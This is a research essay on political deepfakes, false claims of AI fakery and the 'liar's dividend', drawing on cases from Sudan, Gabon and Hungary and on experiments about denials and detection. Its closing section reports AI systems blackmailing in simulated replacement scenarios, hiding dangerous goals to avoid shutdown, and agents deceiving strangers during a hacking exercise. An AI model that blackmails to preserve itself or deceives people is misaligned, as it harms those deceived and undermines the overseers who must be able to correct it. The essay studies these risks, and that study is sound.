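An observer can also look at how a leader has responded to earlier recordings. Direkt36's *Planting a spy pen might have been part of the covert operation* reports that when clips of Magyar's conversations with Vogel appeared online in November 2024, Magyar called them "manipulated, edited" but also "secretly recorded private conversations". He conceded that the conversations took place but disputed the cuts. That objection is legitimate if the editing changed the meaning, but the observer would need to know which words were missing before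 accepting it.

The most useful evidence concerns how the recording was made. A leader who has learned of a forgery may be able to give a journalist or a court a draft, the source footage, a payment record or a message commissioning the work before the recording appears. If he instead fears a genuine recording, he would have to forge such evidence. In March Magyar said how many clips there were, named a platform and gave a rough price, but European Pravda's report of his warning mentions no file, script or named witness.

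## Sudan 2023 to 2024: genuine recordings dismissed as fake

In Sudan, many people refused to believe genuine recordings. Mohamed found that AI-made fakes were still rare in Sudanese feeds, and that false claims of AI fakery did much to make people doubt what they saw and heard. One such claim came from a politician trying to protect himself, and another came from army supporters who said that an enemy commander was dead.

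### The war and the divided civilians

In 2019, after months of protest, Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for thirty years. The Forces of Freedom and Change (FFC), a coalition of parties, professional associations and rebel groups, then shared power with the generals. A military coup ended that arrangement in October 2021, as DFRLab's *Sudan’s precarious information environment and the fight for democracy* (2023) recounts. In April 2023 war broke out between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, is Burhan's former deputy, according to AFP's *Sudan's parallel war on social media* (2025).

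Before the war, the FFC had split into a larger part, which became known as the Central Council, and a breakaway faction, National Accord, made up mainly of rebel movements that had signed a peace agreement in 2020. National Accord's secretary-general was Mubarak Ardol, a former rebel spokesman who ran the state mining company, and Nour al-Daem Taha was one of his deputies, according to Dabanga's *Sudan split-off FFC faction announces new structure*. AllAfrica's *Sudanese Rebels and Opposition Parties Form Alliance* describes how the faction later joined a wider Democratic Bloc, which wanted to end the FFC's position as the main civilian actor in government. Ardol was therefore prominent in one wing but was not a leader whom both wings accepted.

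### Ardol's denial

In the summer of 2023, a recording leaked of Ardol talking with two other politicians, Taha and Abdelwahab Jameel. In it, Ardol mocks the army's leader and says he would accept any offer from the RSF, according to researcher Mohamed Suliman's African Arguments article *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*. Such remarks could hurt him badly with his allies. In April 2026, a journalist said in Al Jazeera's *نائب رئيس مجلس السيادة السوداني يرفض "ديمقراطية واشنطن" ويطالب بـ"عدالة اجتماعية* that the Democratic Bloc fully supports the army and that some of its member movements are fighting alongside it.

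Ardol answered on X with a "joint public statement" from himself and Taha. In it, he falsely claimed that hostile media operators had used AI to make the recording from publicly available samples of his and Taha's voices. "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even those who are deceased," he wrote, apparently alluding to Hemedti. Many Sudanese then wrongly believed that Hemedti was dead and that AI was being used to imitate his voice.

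Mohamed reports that public investigations proved the recording authentic, but neither Mohamed nor Suliman describes the tests. Suliman dates the denial to June 2023, while Mohamed gives June in one place and 16 and 17 July in others. The identification number of each post on X encodes the time of posting, and the number of Ardol's post corresponds to about 5:30 p.m. in Khartoum on 16 July 2023. The June date for the denial is therefore wrong, although the recording may have leaked earlier.

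### What the commenters believed

Mohamed compared the reaction to Ardol's statement with the reaction to a fake recording. In March 2024 the broadcaster Jonny Gould posted the recording, in which al-Burhan seems to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. The recording had 230,000 views by October, according to African Arguments.

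For each post, Mohamed collected about a hundred of the most-liked text comments, removed those with profanity, and labelled the rest by hand in three passes. A comment counted as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the poster's story about it. The label therefore has a different meaning under each post.

| | Fake recording of al-Burhan | Ardol's denial |
|---|---|---|
| Comments analysed | 106 | 105 |
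| Distrustful | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusting | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| What a distrustful commenter rejected | The recording, or Gould's description of it | Ardol's claim that the recording was AI-made |

Mohamed's breakdown of reasons suggests that the fake fooled more people than the ten trusting comments in the first column indicate. Each distrustful comment could have up to three reasons, and the published percentages fit a total of 146 reasons in 87 comments. On that count, 24 of the distrustful comments accepted the recording, or at least did not dispute it, and objected only to Gould's account of it. One argued that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned stood near military sites, so the army was right to use them. Together with the ten trusting comments, that makes 34 of 106, or about a third, that did not question the fake, compared with only 15 that called it fabricated.

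Commenters most often distrusted the audio because of Gould himself. Many considered him an outsider, a paid propagandist or part of an Israeli campaign. Others corrected his claim that al-Burhan led the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan. Commenters could correctly judge the audio fake this way without noticing anything wrong with it, and they might have believed an equally crude fake about Hemedti if an army supporter had posted it.

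These figures do not measure what Sudanese people in general believed. People who reply to political posts tend to be more partisan than those who only read them, and ranking by likes favours whichever side is more numerous under a post. Data from X also exclude the conversations on WhatsApp and in homes where much of the war's disinformation spread. Mohamed reports no check by a second coder. The two posts also differed in author, subject and date, so the gap between 82 and 91 percent does not measure how people treat fakes and false denials. Controlled experiments, in which researchers assign the denial at random, are better suited to that.

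### Why the denial failed

The comments are more useful as a record of the arguments people made against Ardol. By the same kind of count, users rejected the idea that AI could have made the recording in 45 of the 96 distrustful comments. One commenter pointed out that it had three speakers, a GPS device audible in the background after about forty seconds, and two voices overlapping later. He wrote that this would be difficult for AI "at this stage". Others mentioned inside jokes and local slang. Some users asked AI tools what such systems could produce.

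This was reasonable at the time, because Ardol was asking listeners to believe that an unknown enemy had voice-cloning technology well ahead of anything they had heard. The first well-known Sudanese voice-cloning campaign, which imitated al-Bashir on TikTok, began only in late August 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI voice clone of ex-president reaches hundreds of thousands*. More than a year after Ardol's denial, Mohamed Sabry, a Sudanese AI researcher at Dublin City University, told African Arguments that clones of Sudanese dialects still sounded obviously robotic because there was little data to train them on.

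That argument weakens as generators improve. Overlapping speech, background noise and dialect are technical obstacles, and Sabry expected models to learn dialect partly from neighbouring forms of Arabic. A forger can also add the GPS device by hand. In March 2026 Osman Kibir, a former vice-president, called a leaked video of himself criticising al-Burhan "fabricated", according to Sudan Tribune's *Former Sudan official denies authenticity of leaked video criticizing army chief* (2026). Whether or not he was telling the truth, viewers could no longer reject his claim on the grounds that AI was not good enough to make such a video.

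A few commenters also told Ardol that he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. When a convincing forgery takes skill and money, an attacker will probably save it for a prominent target, but once it takes only a few minutes, an attacker could target minor figures too.

Inside jokes should remain useful for longer, because a forger must both know the jokes and imitate the voice. Stolen messages or a former friend could supply real jokes, though. The jokes mainly help listeners who know the speakers, since a stranger hears only that the men seem familiar with one another, which a scriptwriter could invent. An allied leader who has spent months in meetings with Ardol is therefore better placed than the public to judge such a recording, unless the forger is also an insider.

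In twenty-one comments, people gave their distrust of Ardol as a reason to believe the recording. One told him, "Your true nature has been known for a long time." His reputation will not become less persuasive as technology improves, but it is the least reliable guide to whether a recording is authentic, because the same reasoning would lead people to believe a forged recording of an unpopular leader.

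The joint statement added little, since Taha was also on the recording and had the same reason to deny it. Some commenters laughed at the official tone. Ardol had both spread uncertainty and blamed enemies, the two tactics that Schiff and colleagues describe, but almost none of the most-liked comments accepted either.

He nevertheless kept a place among his allies, and in June 2026 he was assistant head of the Democratic Bloc, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese bloc sets conditions for RSF-backed alliance to join political dialogue* (2026). The other leaders may have believed him, or they may have decided that mockery of al-Burhan in a private conversation was not worth another split. Even in the second case, a denial could have been useful because it let them keep working with him without defending what he said.

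### A commander who could not prove he was alive

Hemedti had the opposite problem to Ardol's. Early in the war, army supporters claimed that he was dead and that every new recording of him was artificial, and some politicians repeated the claim. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) reports that a pro-army media figure analysed his voice and movements in an official appearance and concluded that he was either an AI-generated robot or a double who had undergone plastic surgery. Others said he was Hemedti's twin. The campaign continued for months and, according to the newspaper, aimed to disrupt the RSF's tribal and military bases.

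Hemedti was alive. In June 2026, he headed Tasis, a civilian alliance aligned with the RSF. Ardol, who had once hinted that Hemedti was dead, was among those demanding his removal from the post.

In a later survey by Beam Reports, 52.6 percent of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumour of his death believed the video was real. The rest distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed, who cites the survey, does not say how Beam Reports chose the respondents, so they may not represent the country. Of a larger group of 557, a third said the news of his death had made them happy. Mohamed thinks some people wanted Hemedti punished for what the war had done to them, while others hoped his death would end it. They had reasons to keep believing the rumour even if no organised campaign had encouraged them.

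Ardol lied about a recording to protect himself and could have withdrawn the lie, whereas Hemedti's recordings lost their value because other people refused to believe them. Mohamed calls such footage a "perceived deepfake". Some of the people who rejected it were lying for the army, but others sincerely doubted it, and they might not have been persuaded even if the liars had confessed. The public doubt that helps a politician caught on tape also makes it harder for a commander to prove that he is alive.

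Allies who follow Hemedti because of a promise he made need to know whether he can still keep it. If they think he is dead, they will ask who is issuing orders in his name, and some may start negotiating with a possible successor or with the other side.

A recording is weak evidence here because the suspected forgers are the leader's own aides. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Hemedti is alive, and that a living Hemedti would certainly send a message. If the partner thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that a dead commander's aides would forge one, hearing a message should raise his estimate to 91 percent. But concealing the death might hold the force together, so he may put the chance of forgery at 90 percent, in which case the message raises his estimate only to 53 percent. If no message came, he would conclude that Hemedti was dead.

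Catherine Connolly ended a similar doubt about her candidacy by continuing to campaign in public. Appearing at a known place and time would have made Hemedti a target for his enemy, so recordings were his safest way to communicate, even though people were ready to call them fake.

### What the forensic test could settle

On 22 May 2023, five weeks into the war, the RSF released an audio message from Hemedti. *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023), a forensic case file, records two examinations. Medex Forensics found stretches of complete digital silence, which suggested at least careful editing. DeepMedia, a detection company, cut the audio into overlapping two-second pieces and ran them through software it had trained on more than a million synthetic voice samples and two million genuine ones. DeepMedia judged the message authentic with 98 percent confidence.

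The two findings are compatible, since somebody in the RSF could have recorded Hemedti and then removed pauses, mistakes or sounds that might reveal where he was. But the findings do not prove that he was alive on 22 May. DeepMedia's analysis did not cover splicing, so an editor could in principle have assembled the message from older speeches in his real voice. A detector of synthetic speech also cannot establish when someone spoke.

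Even on the narrower question of AI, a sceptic could still discount the software's result. The software missed 3.5 percent of the fakes in its own tests and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of genuine recordings. A listener who began 90 percent sure that the message was synthetic should have been only about 25 percent sure after hearing the result. But the case file lists seven types of generator on which the company had not trained or tested the software. If the listener assumed that the forger had used one of these, and that the software would miss half of such fakes, he would still be 82 percent sure. A listener who did not trust the company at all had no reason to change his mind.

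### Ali Bongo's New Year address

Gabon had a similar crisis four years earlier. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for more than two months, recovering from a stroke, and the government issued vague and sometimes contradictory statements about his health. According to Gizmodo, critics claimed the few images of him showed body doubles. On 31 December 2018 he gave his New Year address in a two-minute video. ADF's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023) describes him as looking stiff and rarely blinking. His right arm barely moved. A political rival, Bruno Ben Moubamba, was among those who called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and failed.

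Forensic analysis did not find that the video was a deepfake. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to a probable mixture of makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery, and ADF reports that independent analysts considered the video likely authentic. Neither source proves that it was. But a stroke explains the immobile arm and altered speech, and a government faking the video would presumably have made the president look healthier.

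It is unclear how much the false deepfake claim contributed to the coup attempt, though it is often said to have set it off. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* calls the video one of the triggers. The risk consultancy AKE (2019), writing nine days after the attempt, said the address had deepened doubts about Bongo's fitness for office. Viewers could have had those doubts because they thought the video was fake, or because they thought it was real and saw a sick man. The plotters also said they wanted to overthrow the whole system of government, for which they considered Bongo merely an instrument, and tension had been building since the disputed election of 2016.

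Authentication would therefore have helped Bongo less than Hemedti. It could have shown that he was alive, but it would also have confirmed how ill he looked. His government made independent confirmation harder by censoring local news sites that questioned his health. The rumours of impersonation continued after the coup attempt. In late 2019, the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019) quoted Julie Owono saying that some people wondered whether someone else was exercising the presidency. Bongo stayed in office until August 2023, when soldiers removed him hours after officials declared him the winner of a third term.

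### A declared fake on national television

Some people in Sudan, meanwhile, believed a fake recording even though its maker had never hidden that it was fake. In March 2024, Obai Alsadig used AI to make a recording of Hemedti and FFC leaders secretly plotting a coup before the war. He told African Arguments that it was satirical, with "weak dialogue", and that he wanted to show how easily anyone could make such a recording. Well-known journalists and national television shared it as authentic that month, before it was taken down.

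Alsadig had stated in a post that the recording was AI-made, but that statement was lost when somebody copied only the audio file. People who received the file later had to judge it by its content and by who had sent it. A state broadcaster was a particularly misleading sender because viewers could assume that its staff had checked the recording.

Like the Turkish rally video, the recording also seemed to prove an accusation that many people had already heard. The previous July, a commenter had reminded Ardol that he had accused the FFC of siding with the "Janjaweed", the Darfur militias from which the RSF grew. Sudan Tribune reported that pro-army operators ran more than 1,500 WhatsApp groups, partly to oppose anti-war civilians.

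This recording was more dangerous to the civilian coalition than the one of Ardol, which embarrassed three men, because it contained the accusation that FFC leaders had helped plan the coup that supposedly led to the war. Several FFC parties had joined Tagaddum, an anti-war alliance. Dabanga reported that Tagaddum invited hold-out parties and rebel movements to discuss a broader front. A party would have had good reason to refuse if it or its members believed the recording. Neither Suliman nor Mohamed reports that any group stayed away because of it.

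Eight months after Ardol falsely claimed that an opponent's evidence was AI-made, the FFC leaders could make the same claim truthfully. Listeners who had learned from Ardol to treat it as a guilty politician's excuse might not have believed them. But Alsadig was willing to say that he had made the recording himself, and Ardol could not have produced such a witness.

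## Experiments on fake recordings and false denials

Nobody knows what Sudanese listeners would have thought of Mubarak Ardol if he had apologised for his recording or said nothing. To measure what a politician gains from a false denial, researchers need to tell people about the same scandal and randomly assign them different responses from the politician. Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

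### Denying a true story

Each participant learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who were no longer active. All four had made offensive or embarrassing remarks, largely about race, ethnicity or gender. In the five studies, 11,820 people read a report of the remarks, and in two of them another 3,467 watched a video instead. The researchers took the text from transcripts of the videos, so both groups got the same words.

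Participants then saw one of two denials that the researchers had written for the politician, except for a control group, which saw no response, as if he hoped the story would blow over. One denial stressed uncertainty. Williamson quotes it in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a brief for the research network EGAP, as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other tried to rally supporters by claiming that "my opponents would say anything to hurt me". If participants had watched a video, the politician also called it a deepfake. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to him, and the researchers combined the four answers into an index.

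The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence in the two studies that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied.

| Denial | Date of study | Gain after a text report | Gain after a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed uncertainty | February 2021 | 0.19 | Not significant |
| Stressed uncertainty | November 2022 | 0.24 | Not significant |
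| Rallied supporters | February 2021 | 0.15 | Not significant |
| Rallied supporters | November 2022 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the first study, about 44 percent of those who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. Across all four studies that compared denial with silence, the average gain after a text report was 0.17 for the uncertainty denial and 0.21 for the rallying denial. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

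A denial that blamed opponents raised support for a politician most in his own party, by 0.28, but also raised it by 0.17 in the other party. Most people in the other party did not become supporters, and on average they moved from strong disapproval to plain disapproval. Still, a coalition leader whose partners' voters dislike her party might gain some support from them too. The gain might disappear if she blamed the partners themselves, which the politicians in the experiment did not do.

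### Why video was different

The researchers had expected denials to work less well against video because people think video is harder to fake. They also point to a difference in wording, since a politician disputing a written report only has to claim that somebody got the story wrong, while one disputing a video has to claim that somebody manufactured it.

The researchers could not establish why the rallying denial worked against video in November 2022 after failing in February 2021. By the later study, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. That study also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and used a different survey company, whose participants paid much closer attention.

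The evidence that denials fail against video is also weaker than the table suggests. The researchers originally planned to average the two kinds of denial, and separated them after reviewers asked for more clarity. Their supplement, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, gives the combined result for November 2022, using an index without the donation question. On that measure, denials raised support by 0.23 after a text report and by 0.11, about half as much, after a video. Both gains were significant.

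If video is hard to deny falsely, a politician who correctly calls a video a deepfake may also struggle to be believed. Schiff and colleagues note that such a politician may get no "truth-teller's dividend." An innocent leader would then gain little from her denial unless she could add other evidence, as Connolly did by continuing to campaign.

### What a denial changes

In October 2021 the researchers compared the uncertainty denial with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. All 2,996 participants read text reports. The uncertainty denial earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. Support after the plain denial did not differ significantly from support after either of the other two responses.

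The comparison with plain denials matters because the liar's dividend is supposed to depend on the existence of actual fakes. The experiments establish that a false denial can help a politician, but politicians made false denials long before deepfakes. If a plain denial works nearly as well as a claim of misinformation, the claim may add little. Alternatively, as Schiff and colleagues suggest, people now hear so much about misinformation that a plain denial brings it to mind anyway. An experiment could separate the two explanations by first reminding half the participants of real deepfakes.

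It is also unclear whether denials work by changing what people believe. In the last study, which used text reports, 44 percent of the control group believed the politician had made the remarks, compared with 36 percent after the uncertainty denial and 35 percent after the rallying one. Three earlier studies, which used a vaguer question, found no change in belief. In one of them, people who accepted the politician's denial were no less likely to believe the scandal, which is hard to explain. Some may have liked a politician who fought back, or wanted a reason to keep supporting him.

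Denials did not reduce general trust in the media compared with silence, but trust was already low, with only 23 to 33 percent of participants in the control groups trusting the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty denial than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

In spring 2021 the researchers also tested whether a fact-check could counter the uncertainty denial. Some participants read the denial followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that the politician had made the comments as originally reported. The denial alone raised support by 0.08, and adding the fact-check reduced the gain to about zero. But the 0.08 gain was only borderline significant and much smaller than in the other studies, so the test does not show whether a fact-check could cancel a gain of 0.24. Everyone in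 that group also saw the fact-check, and they saw it last, whereas a politician would usually respond to one. When the survey ended, fewer than 2 percent of participants clicked on links about spotting false news.

### A later test with genuine video

Convincing video generators became widely available only after these experiments. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested the uncertainty denial against genuine video again (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring words in a speech. Participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk. Some then read a statement calling the video a deepfake, and others read an apology.

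The denial did better than the apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the denial and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The difference is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage Schiff and colleagues found for denials over apologies when they used text.

The two studies do not contradict each other about video, because Schiff and colleagues compared denial with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology and had no silent group. Apologizing for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk, so some of the 1.22-point gap between denial and apology probably reflects harm from the apology. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the belief that the video was fake explains 0.20 points of the gap, or about a sixth. That estimate is rough, because they could randomly assign the politician's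 statement but not participants' belief about the video.

The denial still changed how people saw the recording. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning undecided, Phelan's clip scored 5.21 after the denial and 4.09 after the apology. Comey's scored 4.12 and 3.32. Even after reading Phelan's apology, people were on average undecided about whether the video was real. Slurred speech may look like a technical fault, much as Ali Bongo's stiffness looked artificial to some viewers in Gabon. A politician filmed making a clear, fluent racist remark would have less basis for calling the video fake.

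Leaked recordings of politicians are often audio only, as Ardol's was, but Schiff and colleagues left audio to later research. They cite a working paper by Barari, Lucas and Munger in which fake audio seemed slightly more credible than fake video, although the difference could have been due to chance. If people trust genuine audio about as much as genuine video, false denials of audio should also fail fairly often. But people who know how easy it is to clone a voice might treat audio more like text. An experiment could settle this by presenting the same remarks to participants as text, audio or video and comparing the effects of denial, apology and silence for each.

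### How well people spot a fake

Surveys such as the Hungarian one can only ask people whether they remember being fooled, but in an experiment the researchers know which clips are fake. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed each of 195 adults aged 21 to 40 two genuine and two deepfake clips of public figures speaking. Participants correctly identified 79 percent of the genuine clips and 72 percent of the deepfakes, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the genuine clips, despite being less accurate on them.

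Participants who looked at faces and other features of appearance identified 84 percent of the deepfakes, while those who relied on production quality identified only 48 percent. Those who used clues in the voice, such as tone, correctly identified 81 percent of genuine clips but 69 percent of deepfakes. However, participants chose their own clues and usually used several at once, so these figures do not prove that telling people to look at faces would help.

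People did about as well without sound. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study that used silent clips of celebrities, found that viewers accepted 27 percent of the manipulated clips as genuine. The figure rose to 32 percent when the celebrity was familiar, so recognizing the face did not help. Viewers were much better at spotting human look-alikes, identifying them 95 percent of the time. If that result holds elsewhere, the double that some Sudanese suspected Hemedti of having would be easier to detect than a deepfake.

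Arisoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Neupane and others in which listeners were almost unable to tell fake voices from real ones. This is discouraging for anyone judging a leaked phone call, since there is no face to examine.

Real-world detection rates are probably lower than these. The participants knew that some clips were fake and were looking for them, but people scrolling through a feed usually aren't looking for fakes. The deepfakes also came from public collections, whereas an attacker can make several versions and release the best one.

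Even at Chen and Goh's rates, one person's judgment leaves a great deal of doubt. In the earlier example, the trusting ally's belief in the leader's guilt rose from 10 to 31 percent after a recording appeared. When he examines the recording himself, his belief should rise to 56 percent if it seems genuine and fall to 11 percent if it seems fake. That gives him some evidence, but not enough to justify leaving the alliance or defending the leader without reservation. Asking ten colleagues would help less than he might expect, because a good fake is likely to fool them all in the same way.

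### Fake video against fake text

A fake can hurt a politician even if many viewers are unsure about it. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested this with 2,085 people and several fabricated scandals about an innocent politician, involving sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos substantially damaged his reputation and changed people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Fabricated text-only stories did not have these effects. Videos made by ordinary editing did damage comparable to that of deepfakes, so a deepfake was not necessary, as in the Turkish campaign.

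The title of a working paper by Barari, Lucas and Munger suggests otherwise: "Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media". But a video can be no more credible than a text and still damage a politician more. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) argue in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers who measure only credibility overlook changes in attitude. Someone who gives a written accusation and a video the same 40 percent chance of being true may still feel more disgust after the video.

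People who read the emailed transcript of the Slovak phone call could not hear the unnatural voices. But if written fakes do as little damage as Dan found, the transcript may have persuaded few people who had not also heard the clip. The subtitled version on Facebook would then have been more dangerous to Šimečka than the transcript.

Together with the experiments on denial, Dan's findings suggest that people give more weight to video than to text. A written lie is less likely to turn them against an innocent politician, and a false denial is more likely to make them doubt a true written report. In terms of Bayes's theorem, they seem to assume that f, the chance of a fake if the leader is innocent, is high for text and low for video. If good video generators lead people to trust video only as much as they now trust text, fake videos should do less damage and false denials of genuine ones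 should work better.

### After people learn that it is fake

A correction can help an innocent leader only if people stop relying on the fake once they accept that it is fake. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage from fake scandals. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment from 2021 in which more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands watched either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch fake featured Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat. According to PsyPost's headline, the videos hurt reputations even when viewers realised they were fake.

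Both findings can be true, because a correction may remove only part of the damage. The second is harder to interpret, though, because viewers who realised that a video was fake may already have differed from the others. For example, they may have followed politics more closely or held firmer opinions of Pelosi. The choice of comparison also matters, since a genuine speech can improve a politician's standing and make the fake look more harmful than it was.

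A cleaner test would randomly assign people to three groups. One would see the fake without a warning, one would see it after a warning that it was fake, and one would never see it. The researchers would compare answers only to questions on which the fake could mislead people, such as whether Pelosi supports rioters. If the warned group answered differently from the group that never saw the fake, the fake would have influenced people despite the warning. The researchers would also have to ask whether people in the warned group believed the warning, because those who rejected it would have been deceived just like people who received no warning.

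The wording of a warning probably matters too. Schiff and colleagues used a fact-check that included the politician's name and what he had done, but readers who see only an "AI-generated" label can't tell from it whether the accusation is true.

### Training people to look

Teaching might help if people are mediocre at spotting fakes. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 Americans and gave most of them one of five short lessons. They then tested everyone on ten fake and five real still images. Still images are easier to study than recordings, but judging them is a different skill.

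Without a lesson, participants identified 61 percent of the fake images. A written list of common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised this to 69 percent. The same list with example pictures raised it to 74 percent, the best result of the five lessons. The other three, which were a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work, made no significant difference.

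Two weeks later, none of the lessons had a significant effect. People who had seen the illustrated list identified 68 percent of the fakes, while the untrained group identified 64 percent. Only 764 people took the second test, so the study may have missed a small remaining benefit. Even so, a government that trained voters in the spring could not count on much effect in an autumn election.

Whether training makes people reject genuine evidence matters more to a coalition. Geissler and colleagues conclude that it did not, but their statistical test was inconclusive. People who had seen the illustrated list recognised 80 percent of the real images, while untrained people recognised 84 percent. The results are consistent with both no difference and a loss of about nine percentage points.

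If the averages are right, training improved one kind of judgment and left the other unchanged:

| | Untrained | After the illustrated list |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images called fake | 61% | 74% |
| Real images called fake | 16% | 20% |
| Strength of the verdict "fake" | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Strength of the verdict "real" | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The strength of the verdict "fake" is the first row divided by the second, which measures how much more often people call fake images fake than real ones. After training, people called both kinds of image fake more often, but the verdict was no stronger as evidence than before. Their verdict "real" became more reliable because they mistook fewer fakes for real images. An ally with this training would have more reason to trust a recording he judged real, but a guilty leader could still benefit from the ally's added suspicion.

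Training also assumes that people decide whether a recording is real by looking for errors. In politics they often start from their loyalties, as many of the Sudanese commenters did. A list of errors would have given them something to cite without necessarily changing their conclusion.

### Strangers and allies

All these participants were judging people they had never met, and several of the experiments deliberately used unfamiliar or retired politicians. The participants' answers had no consequences for them. An allied leader has made promises to her own party that depend on the person in the recording, and she may lose a ministry or an election if she misjudges the recording. She also knows how the accused leader talks in private and can ask him about it. The experiments cannot show whether these differences make her harder to fool or quicker to assume the worst.

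The experiments also measured each person's opinion separately. No participant had to guess what the others would do, but such guesses can break a coalition even when nobody believes the fake. A recording could have almost no effect on a leader's support in a survey and still cause her partners to leave because each expects the others to.

Researchers could study fake recordings and false denials with a game played for money by groups of five, made up of one spokesperson and four partners. Each partner can keep $10 or put it into a common fund. If at least three partners contribute, each contributor is supposed to receive $25. Otherwise, contributors lose their money. The spokesperson talks to each partner privately by phone and pays out the fund. He can secretly promise one partner a larger share at another's expense, so the game will produce real betrayals and real recordings of them.

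After several rounds, the researchers leak a recorded call in some groups. If the spokesperson has betrayed someone, they release the genuine recording half the time. If he has not, they clone his voice and release a fake a quarter of the time. They announce both rates at the start, and all the players consent to having their voices cloned. The experiment therefore has known values for r, the chance of a genuine leak if the leader is guilty, and f, the chance of a fake if he is innocent, which no real case has. A partner who thought betrayal 20 percent likely should think it 33 percent likely after hearing a recording. If she says 70 percent, the voice has swayed her more than it should have, unless she noticed some sign that it was real.

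A random draw then decides whether the spokesperson may claim that the voice is cloned or must stay silent. Everyone knows how often the researchers use clones, and a guilty spokesperson would make the claim as readily as an innocent one, so the claim should have no effect. Any effect it did have would measure how persuasive a denial is between people who depend on each other.

Before the next round, each partner privately estimates the chance that the recording is genuine and the chance that each other partner will contribute, and she earns a bonus for accuracy. Given the game's payoffs, she should contribute only if she thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that at least two of the other three will. If she thinks each of them is 70 percent likely to contribute, that chance is 78 percent and she stays. If she thinks each is 40 percent likely, it falls to 35 percent and she leaves,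 even if she is certain that the voice is fake.

The researchers should also vary whether the partners hear the recording together. In some groups all four would hear it together, and in others each would hear it alone, without knowing whether the rest had. If partners leave mainly when they hear it together, but believe it no more often than those who hear it alone, they are reacting to one another. If they leave equally often in both cases, and mostly when they believe the recording, they are reacting to the recording itself.

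Such a study would need many participants because partners influence one another, so each group counts as a single observation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of surviving coalitions from 70 to 50 percent, it would need about 90 groups, or 450 people, in each condition. An afternoon's game also creates only weak alliances. Councillors whose parties already govern a town together would bring years of favours and grudges to the game, but a recording of a cloned voice could do damage outside it if somebody took the recording home.

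## What changes if the attacker is an AI system

As far as anyone knows, people made or commissioned the attacks in the national cases, for goals such as votes, office or a friendlier government next door. A manipulative AI would have another reason to attack a coalition if its members were trying to restrain it. The argument that it would use smears and shields against such a coalition rests on five claims, some better supported than others: the AI would have a motive to prevent joint action, and it could produce convincing media and text, tell each faction a different story, reach leaders in private and keep up many identities at once.

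### A motive to prevent joint action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI system with almost any long-term goal would tend to protect itself, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. People would have good reason to switch it off if they learned that its goals were dangerous, so it would gain by hiding them. Bengio and colleagues also describe AI companies and countries as competing in a race that only global coordination can stop. A system that benefited from the race would therefore gain if that coordination failed.

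Some test results also support this. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. But researchers wrote those scenarios, and threatening one fictional engineer is very different from working for months against a treaty. Dassanayake and colleagues thought that 2025 models probably could not sustain a real campaign of manipulation.

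An AI might also deceive people without any goal of self-preservation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents it had given a hacking exercise were trying to deceive strangers on the internet. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the behaviour to their persistence at the exercise. An agent whose task was to get a data centre approved might likewise treat a coalition of objectors as an obstacle, though its motive would end with the task.

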